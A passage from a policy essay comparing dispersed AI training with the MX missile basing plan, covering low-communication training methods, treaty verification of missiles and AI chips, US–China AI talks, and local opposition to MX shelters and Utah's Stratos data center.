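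That average is misleading if the sites stop training during the exchange. They would have to send all two terabytes in one burst, which would take 1,000 seconds on a 16-gigabit link, as long as the training between exchanges. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) addressed this by dividing the model into fragments, which the sites exchange one at a time, on a staggered schedule, while they keep training.

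Compression reduces the load further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Each participant trained for 30 steps and then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each, which made the messages more than 146 times smaller. It kept a running total of what it had left out and added that to later updates. Participants spent 20 minutes computing for every 70 seconds communicating, so their chips were busy about 94.5 percent of the time. An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, reached 82 percent with a much smaller model.

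The table applies these methods to the trillion-parameter example. It counts only what one site sends.

| Data sent by each site | Average rate | Rate needed to send it in ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TB at every step | 1.6 terabits per second | 1.6 terabits per second |
| 2 TB every 100 steps | 16 gigabits per second | 1.6 terabits per second |
| 0.5 TB every 100 steps (4 bits per parameter) | 4 gigabits per second | 400 gigabits per second |
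| 27 GB every 100 steps (compressed as in Covenant-72B) | 0.2 gigabits per second | 22 gigabits per second |

The last two rows are extrapolations, since the published results for these methods come from much smaller models. Sending less data can also make training less effective. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one copy of the model to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. The estimate draws on *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of DiLoCo at different model sizes. At $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt site, making up the lost compute on a year-long run would cost over $4 billion. A company that can lay its own fiber for a few hundred million dollars would do better to keep its sites synchronized.

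Newer results are more encouraging. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, April 2026) compared training split eight ways with the conventional method on models of up to nine billion parameters and found similar performance at every size. Douillard's summary for Google DeepMind, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), adds that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States using links of only two to five gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. If the quality holds up for the largest models, the argument for dedicated fiber becomes much weaker.

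Volunteers with consumer hardware can now take part in training too. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 machines contributed over the internet, most of them with consumer graphics chips. The team divided the model into seven stages and gave each machine only one. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Each unit of computing power yielded 63 percent as much training as it would have in a conventional cluster.

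These internet runs are still tiny by the standards of the leading companies. Covenant-72B combined the work of at most 20 participants in each round, typically with eight chips each. It used about a thousandth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model. Epoch AI found that internet training was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but doubted that it would catch up this decade. A government trying to protect a frontier project would disperse it among large campuses, so the Google results are more relevant.

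Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, is easier to spread out. Most of the work is generating attempts, which distant sites can do with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project with over 800 machines, the machines generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the model. An attacker could destroy many of the machines generating attempts without stopping the run, so those updating the model would be a more attractive target.

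### What dispersed sites still share

A launch order and a training update differ in almost every respect that matters to a network designer.

| | Launch order | Synchronous training | Low-communication training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message size | Tens of bits | 2 TB | 2 TB or less, sent in pieces |
| Frequency | Perhaps never | Every 10 seconds | Every 17 minutes |
| Tolerable delay | Minutes, even under attack | About a second | Minutes, sometimes longer |
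| If a message is lost | The missile does not fire | Every site waits | One site's work arrives late or is lost |
| Shared nodes | Control centers, aircraft, transmitters | Cables, scheduler, software, credentials | Coordinator, software, credentials |

The training figures come from the trillion-parameter example. Missing an update costs money, but the developer can restart from a checkpoint once the link is back. A launch order that arrives a day late may be worthless. AI networks therefore don't have to meet the demanding standard set for nuclear command. But sites sharing a training run depend on one another until it ends, whereas a missile needs the network only until it receives its order.

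Splitting a synchronous run can make it less reliable. Suppose each of 23 sites is working and reachable 99.9 percent of the time. If problems at different sites are independent, all 23 are available together only 97.7 percent of the time. A run that needs every site would lose more than eight days a year, compared with about nine hours for a single site. Large clusters already break down often. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 chips. Operators handle these interruptions with spare machines and frequent checkpoints, and dividing a run adds more interruptions.

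Cables are the easiest shared node to duplicate. If sites are connected in a ring, they can still exchange data after one break by sending it the long way around, but more slowly. A second break splits them into two groups. In Epoch AI's example, a complete second network along separate routes would double the network cost to about $820 million, still less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Low-communication training also gives engineers time to repair breaks, because the sites can work alone between exchanges.

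Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into groups called learners, which train independently and send their results to a central program, the syncer. The syncer is harder to replace than a learner. It can proceed with results from as few as one learner, giving the missing ones a weight of zero, which serves the same purpose as the MX missiles' plan for reassigning targets. A learner that has been absent for a long time copies the current model from another learner before it rejoins.

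In the main test, the researchers simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system did 88 percent of the useful work it could have done without failures. A conventional system that could continue without its failed chips did 58 percent.

This is good evidence that the method can withstand ordinary breakdowns, but weaker evidence that it can withstand an attack. The simulated failures were random and hit individual chips, while an enemy would choose its targets. The syncer also kept running throughout. It needs no AI chips, so the researchers split it across reliable ordinary processors. That reduces the risk from accidents, but if all the parts depend on one building or one operator, they are still a single target, much as the launch control centers were.

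The internet projects have many participants, but they also have central parts. In Covenant-72B, a program called a validator decides whose updates count, and the updates pass through one company's storage service. Agora has a single "Authorizer" that admits new machines. Losing the Authorizer would be less serious, since machines already in the run could continue, but no replacements could join them. Designers may be able to do without some of these central parts. For example, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design based on gossip, in which participants compare results with a few others at a time instead of all at once.

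A coordinator controlled by an intruder is more dangerous than one that has stopped, because it can send out a corrupted update that each site will copy into its own model. Launch orders are authenticated to guard against false commands, and training systems need similar checks. Covenant-72B's validator tests a sample of the updates to see whether they improve the model, and the system scales down unusually large ones. These checks limit the harm one participant can do, but everyone still has to trust the validator.

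Shared software and credentials are the hardest weakness to remove. A flaw in software that every site uses, or an administrator's account that opens every site, could let an intruder stop the whole training run at once, and adding another site doesn't help. Electromagnetic pulse posed a similar threat to the MX because it could disable widely separated equipment in the same instant. OTA generally advised providing several links that would fail in different ways. For an AI developer, that would mean separate accounts for each site, checkpoints that no single account can delete, and staff who can run a site without help from headquarters.

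Dispersing the chips therefore removes the single point of failure only if the developer disperses control of them too. Otherwise the weak point moves from the campus to the network, where an attacker may be able to reach it without a missile and without being identified. A developer can test how well it has dispersed control by disconnecting one site during an ordinary training run, then the coordinator, then the central login system, and checking whether the remaining sites can keep working.

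## Showing an arms-control partner what has been dispersed

A government that hides its missiles from attack may still want a rival to know how many it has. Otherwise the rival may overestimate the number and build more of its own, and neither side can trust a treaty that sets limits. But whatever helps a rival count missiles may also help it find them. Governments that agreed to limit AI training would face a similar problem with dispersed chips.

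Missile ships show how hard it can be to let an arms-control partner count weapons without helping it find them. SALT II would have banned ICBMs on surface ships because negotiators found no way to count the missiles while keeping the ships reasonably safe, according to *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of OTA's 1981 study. Distinctive markings would have let the Soviets count the ships, but also identify and follow them. Keeping the ships in certain waters would have narrowed the Soviet navy's search.

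### Counting MX missiles from above

Under SALT II, each country was to check on the other by "national technical means", mainly its own satellites and radars. GAO described how the Air Force planned to let Soviet satellites count the MX missiles:

1. Crews would assemble each missile and its launcher in a separate area, in view of satellites.
2. They would drive the missile to its cluster on a dedicated network of roads, the only ones strong and wide enough for the special vehicles.
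3. They would remove a barrier at the cluster, bring the missile in and put the barrier back. Satellites would be able to see if anyone disturbed the barrier later. The launcher would stay in that cluster for its working life.
4. At least once a year, crews would uncover two view ports in the roof of every shelter so that satellites could look inside.

The Soviets would then have known that each cluster of 23 shelters held one missile, but not which shelter it was in. Opening the ports might have revealed the missile's location for a while, so the Air Force would probably have had to reshuffle the cluster after closing them.

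The need for this openness had already counted against vertical shelters, the cheapest design. The Air Force estimated that the barriers, ports and other extra features would cost about $1 billion. Two ports in each of 4,600 shelters would have meant removing 9,200 covers a year, or about 25 a day, each under five feet of earth. Each port was also an opening in a roof that had to withstand a nearby nuclear blast.

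GAO thought the open assembly area and dedicated roads should be enough to prevent the United States from adding missiles undetected. It asked the Defense Department to reconsider the other features, especially the ports. By then the Air Force had cut the ports from four per shelter to two and was considering a single barrier for all the clusters in a valley.

The extra features made more sense as diplomacy. The Defense Department hoped they would set a precedent, so that the Soviets would have to make any mobile missile of their own just as easy to count. OTA expected American negotiators to ask for some procedures that were useful but not essential, so that they could trade those away and keep the essential ones.

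The two governments also disagreed about what to count. SALT II banned new fixed launchers, and the Soviets held that every shelter was one. By that count, 4,600 shelters would have broken the ban and far exceeded the treaty's ceiling of 820 launchers for multiple-warhead ICBMs. The Americans replied that a shelter could not fire anything without the separate launcher that traveled with the missile. The two sides never settled the question. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty, which the United States never ratified. An AI treaty could face a similar dispute over whether ten linked sites training one model count as ten data centers or one.

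Missiles in storage were a more serious gap. Both countries routinely built more missiles than they had silos for, to use as spares and in tests and crew training. Soule and Davison explained that the SALT agreements left production and stockpiles unlimited because both were so hard to monitor. A Soviet copy of the MX system would have made these spares more dangerous. A new silo takes a long time to build and is built in plain view, but a shelter system would already have thousands of empty shelters, with roads, crews and command links. OTA warned that the Soviets might then find it fairly easy to move stored missiles into the shelters, either secretly or in a sudden open break with the treaty, known as "breakout".

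### How START tracked mobile missiles

By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union was deploying ICBMs on trucks and would later deploy them on trains, so a new treaty had to cover mobile missiles. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, allowed each country 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, including no more than 1,100 on mobile ICBMs. To enforce the limit on mobile ICBMs, the two countries agreed to track each one from the factory until it was destroyed. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes this as "something of a 'cradle-to-grave' monitoring regime".

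Before START, the United States estimated Soviet missile production from satellite images. Satellites could not watch a factory all the time, and their images did not reliably show which vehicles carried missiles. START let American monitors stay at the gate of the plant in Votkinsk that assembled the SS-25. According to DTRA, the Pentagon agency responsible for the monitoring, the monitors could measure every vehicle that left and look inside any large enough to hold a missile.

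Each missile carried a unique identifier, much like a serial number. The U.S. State Department's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol* allowed inspectors to read the identifier on the missile's launch canister and check it against the agreed database. A short-notice inspection could therefore expose an undeclared missile brought to a declared base.

The United States had no mobile ICBMs, so the Soviets would have had to admit monitors without sending any of their own. To win their agreement, the United States classified the MX as a mobile missile and opened the plant that made its first stage to Soviet monitors.

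The treaty also restricted where the missiles could go. According to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, road-mobile launchers had to be based in "restricted areas" of no more than five square kilometers, with at most ten launchers in each. The garages there could not have room for more launchers than the country had declared. The launchers could make routine movements within a surrounding deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, slightly smaller than England. Missile trains could use no more than seven garrisons.

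Other rules governed what each side had to report or display:

- A country had to give at least 24 hours' notice before relocating a mobile missile to another base, and report its arrival within 48 hours.
- It could scatter its missiles for an exercise and report this up to 18 hours later. Inspectors could then count the missiles that came back.
- Up to seven times a year, it had to display certain missiles, launchers or bombers at the other side's request. For mobile missiles on trucks, crews had 12 hours to open the garage roofs and bring the launchers into view. One request could cover no more than a tenth of the country's road-mobile launchers, all at one base.
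- It could keep no more than 250 undeployed missiles of mobile types, which narrowed the gap that SALT II had left.

In a real crisis, either country could declare an "operational dispersal", send out any number of missiles for any length of time, and suspend notifications and inspections. The negotiators accepted that each country would lose some ability to count the other's missiles when hiding them mattered most.

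By Hobson's formula for attacks on mobile missiles, a single half-megaton warhead could destroy all ten SS-25 trucks in a restricted area. If the trucks had scattered across a deployment area of the maximum size, an attacker would have needed about 720 warheads to cover it, roughly a seventh of all the ballistic missile warheads the treaty allowed. The Soviets could therefore let the Americans count the trucks in their restricted areas and still protect them by dispersing them.

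A country can therefore prove how many missiles it has without revealing where each one is at a given moment. The total changes slowly, so a count is still useful to an inspector a month later. By then, the missiles will have moved, and their old locations will be nearly useless to an attacker.

The Congressional Research Service points out that no treaty is completely verifiable. In the 1970s, American officials asked only for high confidence that they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A few hidden missiles would have made little difference among thousands of warheads.

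New START, the treaty that followed in 2010, dropped the factory monitors and the reports on exercises. By then the United States had 15 years of records, and Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s. Some critics still objected that the United States would no longer count new missiles itself. A first AI agreement would start without such records, so it would probably need something like the earlier treaty's stricter monitoring.

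### What an AI agreement would count

Researchers have proposed ways to monitor chips, sites, power use and training runs.

| What to count | Closest missile equivalent | How a treaty partner could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Missiles leaving the factory | Production records, serial numbers, inspections, location checks built into the chip |
| Sites | Bases and shelters | Satellite images, permits, inspections |
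| Power | None | Meters, heat and cooling measurements |
| Large training runs | Warheads on a missile | Records of what each chip did, tests on samples of the work, limits on network links |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on chips instead of looking for secret data centers. Only a few companies can make the chips, and moving a chip doesn't change it. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave.

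Chips could later report their own locations. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly how far it was from each one. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so engineers would have to make the key very hard to extract. This method could reveal only a chip's general location, much as each side under START knew only that a missile truck was somewhere in a large deployment area.

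Checking what the chips do is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center records its chips' work and inspectors verify enough of it to show that the remaining time was too short for a forbidden training run. Suppose a country has N chips running for T hours, each doing r useful operations an hour, and inspectors verify a share v of the work. The country has shown that it stayed below a limit of C operations if:

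(1 − v) × N × T × r < C

If an agreement limits training runs to 10^26 operations, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order on AI, inspectors monitoring a million chips for a year have to account for more than 99 percent of the chips' time. This assumes each chip does about 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, which is typical of an Nvidia H100. Raising the limit to 10^27 lowers the required share to about 92 percent. A single forbidden training run could defeat the purpose of an AI agreement, so inspectors have less room for error than under the missile treaties, where one extra missile did not change the strategic balance.

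Inspectors could verify part of the work by repeating it in a data center that both governments trust, but no such data center exists yet. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the technical methods to take years of research. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers need no new technology and have long been used in other fields.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban large-scale training but let companies keep running existing AI services on existing chips. A technical body could tell the two uses apart by limiting the speed of connections between chips and by collecting clues from a data center's power use, heat and network traffic. The 2026 studies of chip ownership and power measurement would supply some of the tools, but not a complete inspection system.

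### Why dispersal makes verification harder

An agreement would be easiest to monitor if it covered only a few large campuses. Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to stay on such campuses as long as nobody restricts them. But developers can split a run among several medium-sized sites, so a treaty that exempted every site below a certain size might not cover it. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor relatively small data centers, for example those with 5,000 chips.

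Dispersal would make verification much more work. The 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted could fill at most about 200 sites of 100,000 chips each, but about 4,000 sites of 5,000. Each site would need its own inspections, cameras or meters, and satellites would be less reliable at finding the small ones.

Dispersal also conflicts with one of the more promising inspection methods. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the updates that training sites exchange. A developer that spread a permitted training run across several sites for protection would need the fast outside links that this rule forbids. Low-communication training also weakens the method, because it reduces the traffic that inspectors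 would be trying to block.

Inspections could also reveal which site to attack. Most large data centers are already visible, so the secret worth protecting is which one hosts the important training run. An inspector with a power meter might learn that at once. A rival preparing to sabotage AI projects, as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction envisages, would value that information.

START's negotiators could keep missile locations secret by letting some reports arrive late. The same delay would work badly for AI. If inspectors learned of a prohibited training run only after it had finished, the model would already exist, and its owner could copy it in minutes.

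Inspection equipment that reported only a yes or no might ease this problem. Scher and Thiergart describe secure processors that would sit beside AI chips and check their work without exposing sensitive information. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. In principle, such a system could confirm that a country's training stayed within an agreed limit without identifying the sites involved. But both governments would have to trust the hardware, and a rival that found a flaw could learn the information the hardware was supposed to hide.

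### What a count of chips leaves out

Monitors at Votkinsk could check every missile because missiles are huge and the factory made only dozens a year. Chip factories make millions of AI chips, and a single truck can carry thousands. Serial numbers would still help, but inspectors could physically check only a sample after the chips left the factory.

START also covered weapons that the negotiating governments owned, whereas private companies own most AI chips. The companies rent many of these chips to customers, some of them abroad, who have their own reasons to keep their work confidential. According to the 2025 draft treaty's commentary, governments already monitor some private commercial facilities continuously, so the obstacle to monitoring is mainly political and commercial.

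The most important difference is that a missile has one purpose, while a chip used to answer customers' questions can be used to train a model the next day. Every chip serving users is therefore like a stored missile beside an empty shelter. START could limit stored missiles to 250, but no government is likely to limit the chips that banks and hospitals use so tightly.

Satellites couldn't see how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone, so START's negotiators assigned each type of missile a fixed number and allowed ten inspections a year to check that missiles carried no more than that. An AI agreement could similarly treat every chip as if it were training full time. Inspectors would then need to count only chips, but the agreement would restrict ordinary uses of AI as tightly as the most dangerous ones.

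### The US–China talks

The United States and China have discussed AI safety several times in 2026 but have not announced anything close to these measures. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries held talks on AI in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

A summit in the United States followed within days. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported China's account, in which President Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a communication channel for serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or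 what each side would tell the other.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments also plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. Five days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

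Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Scher and Thiergart think export controls can make verification easier by keeping chips in fewer countries, but the controls may also make China less willing to let inspectors count its chips.

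In these reports, neither country commits to declaring its chips, listing its data centers or admitting inspectors. An alert channel could still prevent a misunderstanding, for example if a company suddenly moved a training run during a crisis. START's notification rules were far more specific, listing the events each side had to report and requiring the other side to acknowledge each notice within an hour. The United States and the Soviet Union took 15 years to get from the first SALT agreements, which relied on satellites, to the 1987 treaty that put monitors outside each other's missile factories.

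## Local opposition to MX basing and to data centers

Dispersal also depends on the people who live where the missiles or chips would go. Nevadans and Utahns fought the MX shelters from 1979 until Reagan cancelled them in 1981. In 2026 people in northern Utah fought a single AI campus. As first proposed, it would have covered nearly twice the land that the Air Force planned to fence for all 4,600 MX shelters.

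### What the shelters would have meant for Nevada and Utah

The Air Force chose desert valleys where few people lived and the federal government already controlled much of the land. The missile clusters would have spread across about 8,000 square miles, but fences would have closed off only 25 to 33 square miles, depending on the official estimate. The higher figure works out to about four and a half acres per shelter. The Air Force promised that ranchers and hunters could keep using the unfenced land.

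Many residents did not believe this. One economist estimated that the Air Force would have to fence 25,000 square miles, according to an American Historical Association article (2022). That is about 750 times GAO's figure and three times the area of the clusters. The estimate is not a credible reading of the plan, but residents had some basis for distrust, because GAO had found that keeping the missiles' locations secret might require limits on public access outside the fences.

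At a town meeting in Milford, Utah, in February 1980, a cattleman named Vern Wood predicted that grazing around the clusters would be impossible and that the project would put his company out of business. He also said the county had no water to spare. According to the American Historical Association, the MX system could have used 100 billion gallons over its lifetime, enough to supply Las Vegas for almost six years.

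Construction worried people as much as the finished system. Bradley writes in *The MX Missile Project*, a chapter of local history, that residents of Beaver County, which includes Milford, considered an influx of 12,000 to 105,000 workers. The county had about 4,400 people. The range was too wide for anyone to plan for housing, schools or policing.

The shelters would also have made the region a target, because they were meant to draw thousands of Soviet warheads. Critics called the plan a "nuclear sponge". Van Frank (2012), in *Citizen Activists Derail MX Missile System*, quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff telling residents, "We're sorry that someone has to be the bull's-eye, but you're it!"

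Some residents wanted the project anyway. Jay Hiatt told the Milford meeting that young people had to leave town to find work, and that he would accept the MX if it brought growth. Another speaker thought a "silent majority" didn't object to the missile itself and mainly feared a change in their way of life. Senator Howard Cannon of Nevada welcomed the jobs and federal spending, and at first nearly all of Utah's elected representatives agreed with him.

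The Milford City Council asked the Air Force to put one of the system's main bases as close to town as possible, but it did not want the county to get only shelters, which would bring little economic benefit. A dispersed system has many shelter sites and few bases, so most places get only shelters.

### Ranchers, Shoshone activists and a church

The opposition united people who often disagreed with each other. Many white ranchers supported the Sagebrush Rebellion, a movement against federal control of western land. One couple from Pioche, Nevada, wrote to their governor that they already disliked the Bureau of Land Management's controls and now expected the missile range to take the rest of the area's good land.

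Western Shoshone activists objected to federal control for a different reason. They held that the land was theirs under the 1863 Treaty of Ruby Valley. Many already supported Mary and Carrie Dann, two Shoshone ranchers who refused to pay the bureau's grazing fees. In October 1979 the Western Shoshone Sacred Lands Association sued the United States, arguing that the MX plan violated the treaty. "This is the only portion of earth that we belong to," said Glenn Wasson, one of its representatives.

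Utahns United Against MX worked with environmentalists, peace groups, religious leaders, conservative farmers and "downwinders", people who had lived in the path of fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada and so had particular reason to doubt official assurances.

Federal law also gave opponents a formal way to object, because it required the Air Force to publish a draft statement of the project's environmental effects and take comments before going ahead. A Utah research consortium reviewed the draft for Governor Scott Matheson in 1981, so state officials did not have to rely on the Air Force's account.

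In May 1981 the First Presidency of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the church's highest governing body, declared that it did not want the MX in Utah. Most Utahns belonged to the church, and many of them were conservatives who usually supported the military. The statement let them oppose the missile without seeming unpatriotic.

### Why Reagan cancelled the shelters

Van Frank calls the church's statement the "final blow", but Reagan explained in October that the Soviet Union could build missiles faster than the United States could build shelters. However, most of the strategic objections, including doubts about secrecy and cost, dated from 1979, and Carter had gone ahead despite them.

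Reagan, who became president in 1981, had different allies from his predecessor, and some of them opposed the shelters. Senator Paul Laxalt of Nevada, who spoke for the rural opponents, had been close to Reagan since both were governors in the 1960s. Reagan had campaigned as a supporter of the Sagebrush Rebellion, and some of the fiercest critics of the shelters had also voted for him. He announced the cancellation of the shelters two weeks after a reportedly bitter meeting with Laxalt and Senator Jake Garn of Utah.

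The timing doesn't support a purely local explanation. Weinberger's review of the basing options began in March, before the church's statement. In September, four months after the statement, the leading option was still a smaller shelter system, so the opposition had not yet ruled out shelters altogether.

Local opposition had probably helped to shrink the shelter plans, though. The smaller version was attractive partly because it would disturb less land. But a small shelter system protected almost nothing, so any compromise with its neighbors that eliminated most of the shelters left no reason to build the rest.

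Bradley gives another explanation, that Reagan preferred his space-based Strategic Defense Initiative. That can't account for the 1981 decision, because Reagan did not announce the initiative until March 1983.

It probably took both local opposition and strategic doubts to end the shelter plan. Carter had backed the plan despite the doubts, and a president convinced the shelters would work might have overruled Nevada and Utah. Reagan faced pressure from his own supporters to drop a plan he had good military reasons to distrust. His later plans for the MX relied on places that already hosted missiles or bombers, where he could expect less resistance.

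### The Stratos project in Box Elder County

The 40,000-acre campus that Vogt and Kollars listed among the largest AI projects is planned for Hansel Valley, Utah, near the northern end of the Great Salt Lake. The project, called Stratos, is the idea of Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor known from the television show *Shark Tank*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Kevin O’Leary wants to build a massive $100 billion data center*, reported that the nine-gigawatt campus would use more electricity than the rest of the state.

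O'Leary worked through the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a Utah state agency. The state created it about two decades ago to help keep an Air Force base open, but it has since sponsored projects with much weaker military ties, including a luxury ski resort, according to On Point's *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center*. MIDA's director, Paul Morris, said an Air Force official had asked the agency to find a site for a very large data center as a matter of national security.

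The Salt Lake Tribune's *Timeline* (2026) records how quickly the plan moved. O'Leary met Governor Spencer Cox in January. The three county commissioners first heard the details on 25 March, at a meeting held without public notice, and complained that planning had gone so far without them. Most residents could first have heard of the plan at the first public hearing, on 22 April. MIDA's board approved the project two days later, and the commissioners approved it on 4 May, 12 days after the hearing.

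About a thousand people came to the May meeting. After protesters shouted them down, the commissioners moved to another room and voted 3–0 by video. KPCW (2026), a local radio station, reported that Commissioner Tyler Vincent had defended the landowners' right to do as they liked with their property. The commissioners also had few legal grounds for refusing, because the county had no rules for data centers and had never zoned much of its land.

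Water was the main objection. The first application would have transferred 1,900 acre-feet a year, or about 620 million gallons, from ranching to the campus. Thousands of people paid $15 each to file protests, and the applicants withdrew the application in May. O'Leary's company filed a new application in October for a campus with 11 clusters of buildings and a 7.5-gigawatt gas plant. The environmental law firm Earthjustice estimates that the project would use about 987 acre-feet a year, roughly half the earlier amount.

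The company argues that this is not new water, since ranches already use it for irrigation, and that more water would reach the Great Salt Lake than before. Ben Abbott, an ecologist who campaigns for the lake, doubts the figures. He says in KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center* that the power plant would have to use water 10 to 100 times more efficiently than the best existing plants. At full output, all 987 acre-feet would give the plant only about five gallons per megawatt-hour. Air-cooled plants use far less water than those with cooling towers, but Abbott complains that the application does not explain how the plant would reach such a low figure.

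The protests soon affected politicians who had supported the plan. On 1 June Stuart Adams, president of the state Senate and chairman of MIDA's board, asked O'Leary to cut the site to 10,000 acres. O'Leary called the demand "outrageous" but three days later offered 20,000 acres, with buildings on half the land. Adams lost his Republican primary later that month, as did both commissioners who were up for reelection.

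Opponents have had less success stopping the project itself. The county attorney rejected their attempt to put the approval to a public vote, and they sued. In another lawsuit, the plaintiffs are asking a court to declare MIDA unconstitutional. On 2 December 2026 the commissioners banned large data centers from the county's unincorporated areas, but the ban does not apply to Stratos, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*.

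The water application is now before the state engineer. Opponents filed more than 900 formal protests by the 1 December deadline, including one from the state's own wildlife agency, according to *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026). A decision could take 18 months. The project also needs other permits, so construction may be years away.

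### The case for the campus

Supporters have a stronger economic case than one might guess from the size of the protests. The Utah Governor's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions Stratos Project Area* projects that the county will initially gain $30 million a year in revenue, rising to as much as $108 million when the campus is complete. The higher figure is about $1,800 a year for each of the county's roughly 60,000 residents. The developer has also promised $16.2 million to cover early costs such as policing and firefighting.

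The Governor's Office expects thousands of construction jobs over ten years and 2,000 permanent ones. The October water application lists 4,850 employees, more than twice as many, so the job figures are uncertain. The campus would generate its own power, so it should not add demand to the local grid. Ranchers could lease back land for grazing.

Some landowners have come to accept the plan. Leia Larsen of the Tribune described a rancher who was worried about it in February but later agreed to sell. Ranchers had less to gain from MX shelters because many of them grazed cattle on federal land, which they could not sell.

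### Opposition beyond Utah

Stratos was unusually large and the process unusually fast, but polls suggest that many Americans would object to a more ordinary project too. In a March 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, including 48 percent who strongly opposed it (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Only 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant in the same poll (Washington Examiner, *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*).

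Other polls found different levels of opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* puts it at 61 percent, up from 49 percent in February and March. Gallup's figure from around the same time was about 20 points higher, perhaps because Gallup asked specifically about AI data centers. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* surveyed 3,200 people and found 65 percent opposed.

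The rise in opposition to data centers is clearer than its exact level. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), the share of respondents opposed to a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28 percent in January to 50 percent in October. Kennedy (2026) reported for the Pew Research Center, in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, that many people know little about data centers, so opinions may still change.

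Governments have begun to respond. New York and Texas have paused permits for large data centers, and several Utah counties have temporarily stopped considering new ones. Utah's legislators are drafting a bill rather than planning a statewide pause. The bill would cut tax incentives and require every proposal to start with a city or county, according to Banta (2026), in *Utahns don’t want data centers, but they are coming*. MIDA could then support a project but no longer originate one. The speaker of the Utah House has also said MIDA should not decide on new data centers, according to KSL's *A 'huge mistake': MIDA should not decide new data centers*.

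Opponents elsewhere have gone to court over permits and water:

- In Wisconsin, an environmental group asked a state court to cancel a permit for a $15 billion data center, arguing that the state had not done the required environmental review, according to Farah (2026), in *Lawsuit*.
- In New Mexico, a conservation group sued the state engineer for approving hundreds of millions of gallons of water just to build a campus, as it announced in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges New Mexico’s OK of Water for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026).
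- In Texas, two groups accused developers of using fast-track permits meant for minor polluters, according to Law360's *AI Data Centers Accused Of Skirting Enviro Permits In Texas*.

Local objections don't always succeed. In 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data center. The developer sued, and the township settled and let the project go ahead. A small local government may not be able to afford a long lawsuit against a company that is spending billions.

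### Who could overrule the neighbors

The MX and Stratos disputes took place in similar country, but the projects differed in who controlled the land and who could approve them.

| | MX shelters | Stratos |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 8,000 square miles in clusters, 25 to 33 fenced | 62 square miles at first, later 31 |
| Water | Up to 100 billion gallons over the system's life | About 320 million gallons a year |
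| Jobs | 12,000 to 105,000 in construction | Thousands in construction, 2,000 to 4,850 permanent |
| Landowner | Mostly the federal government | Mostly private ranchers |
| Who decides | The president and Congress | County, state agencies and courts |
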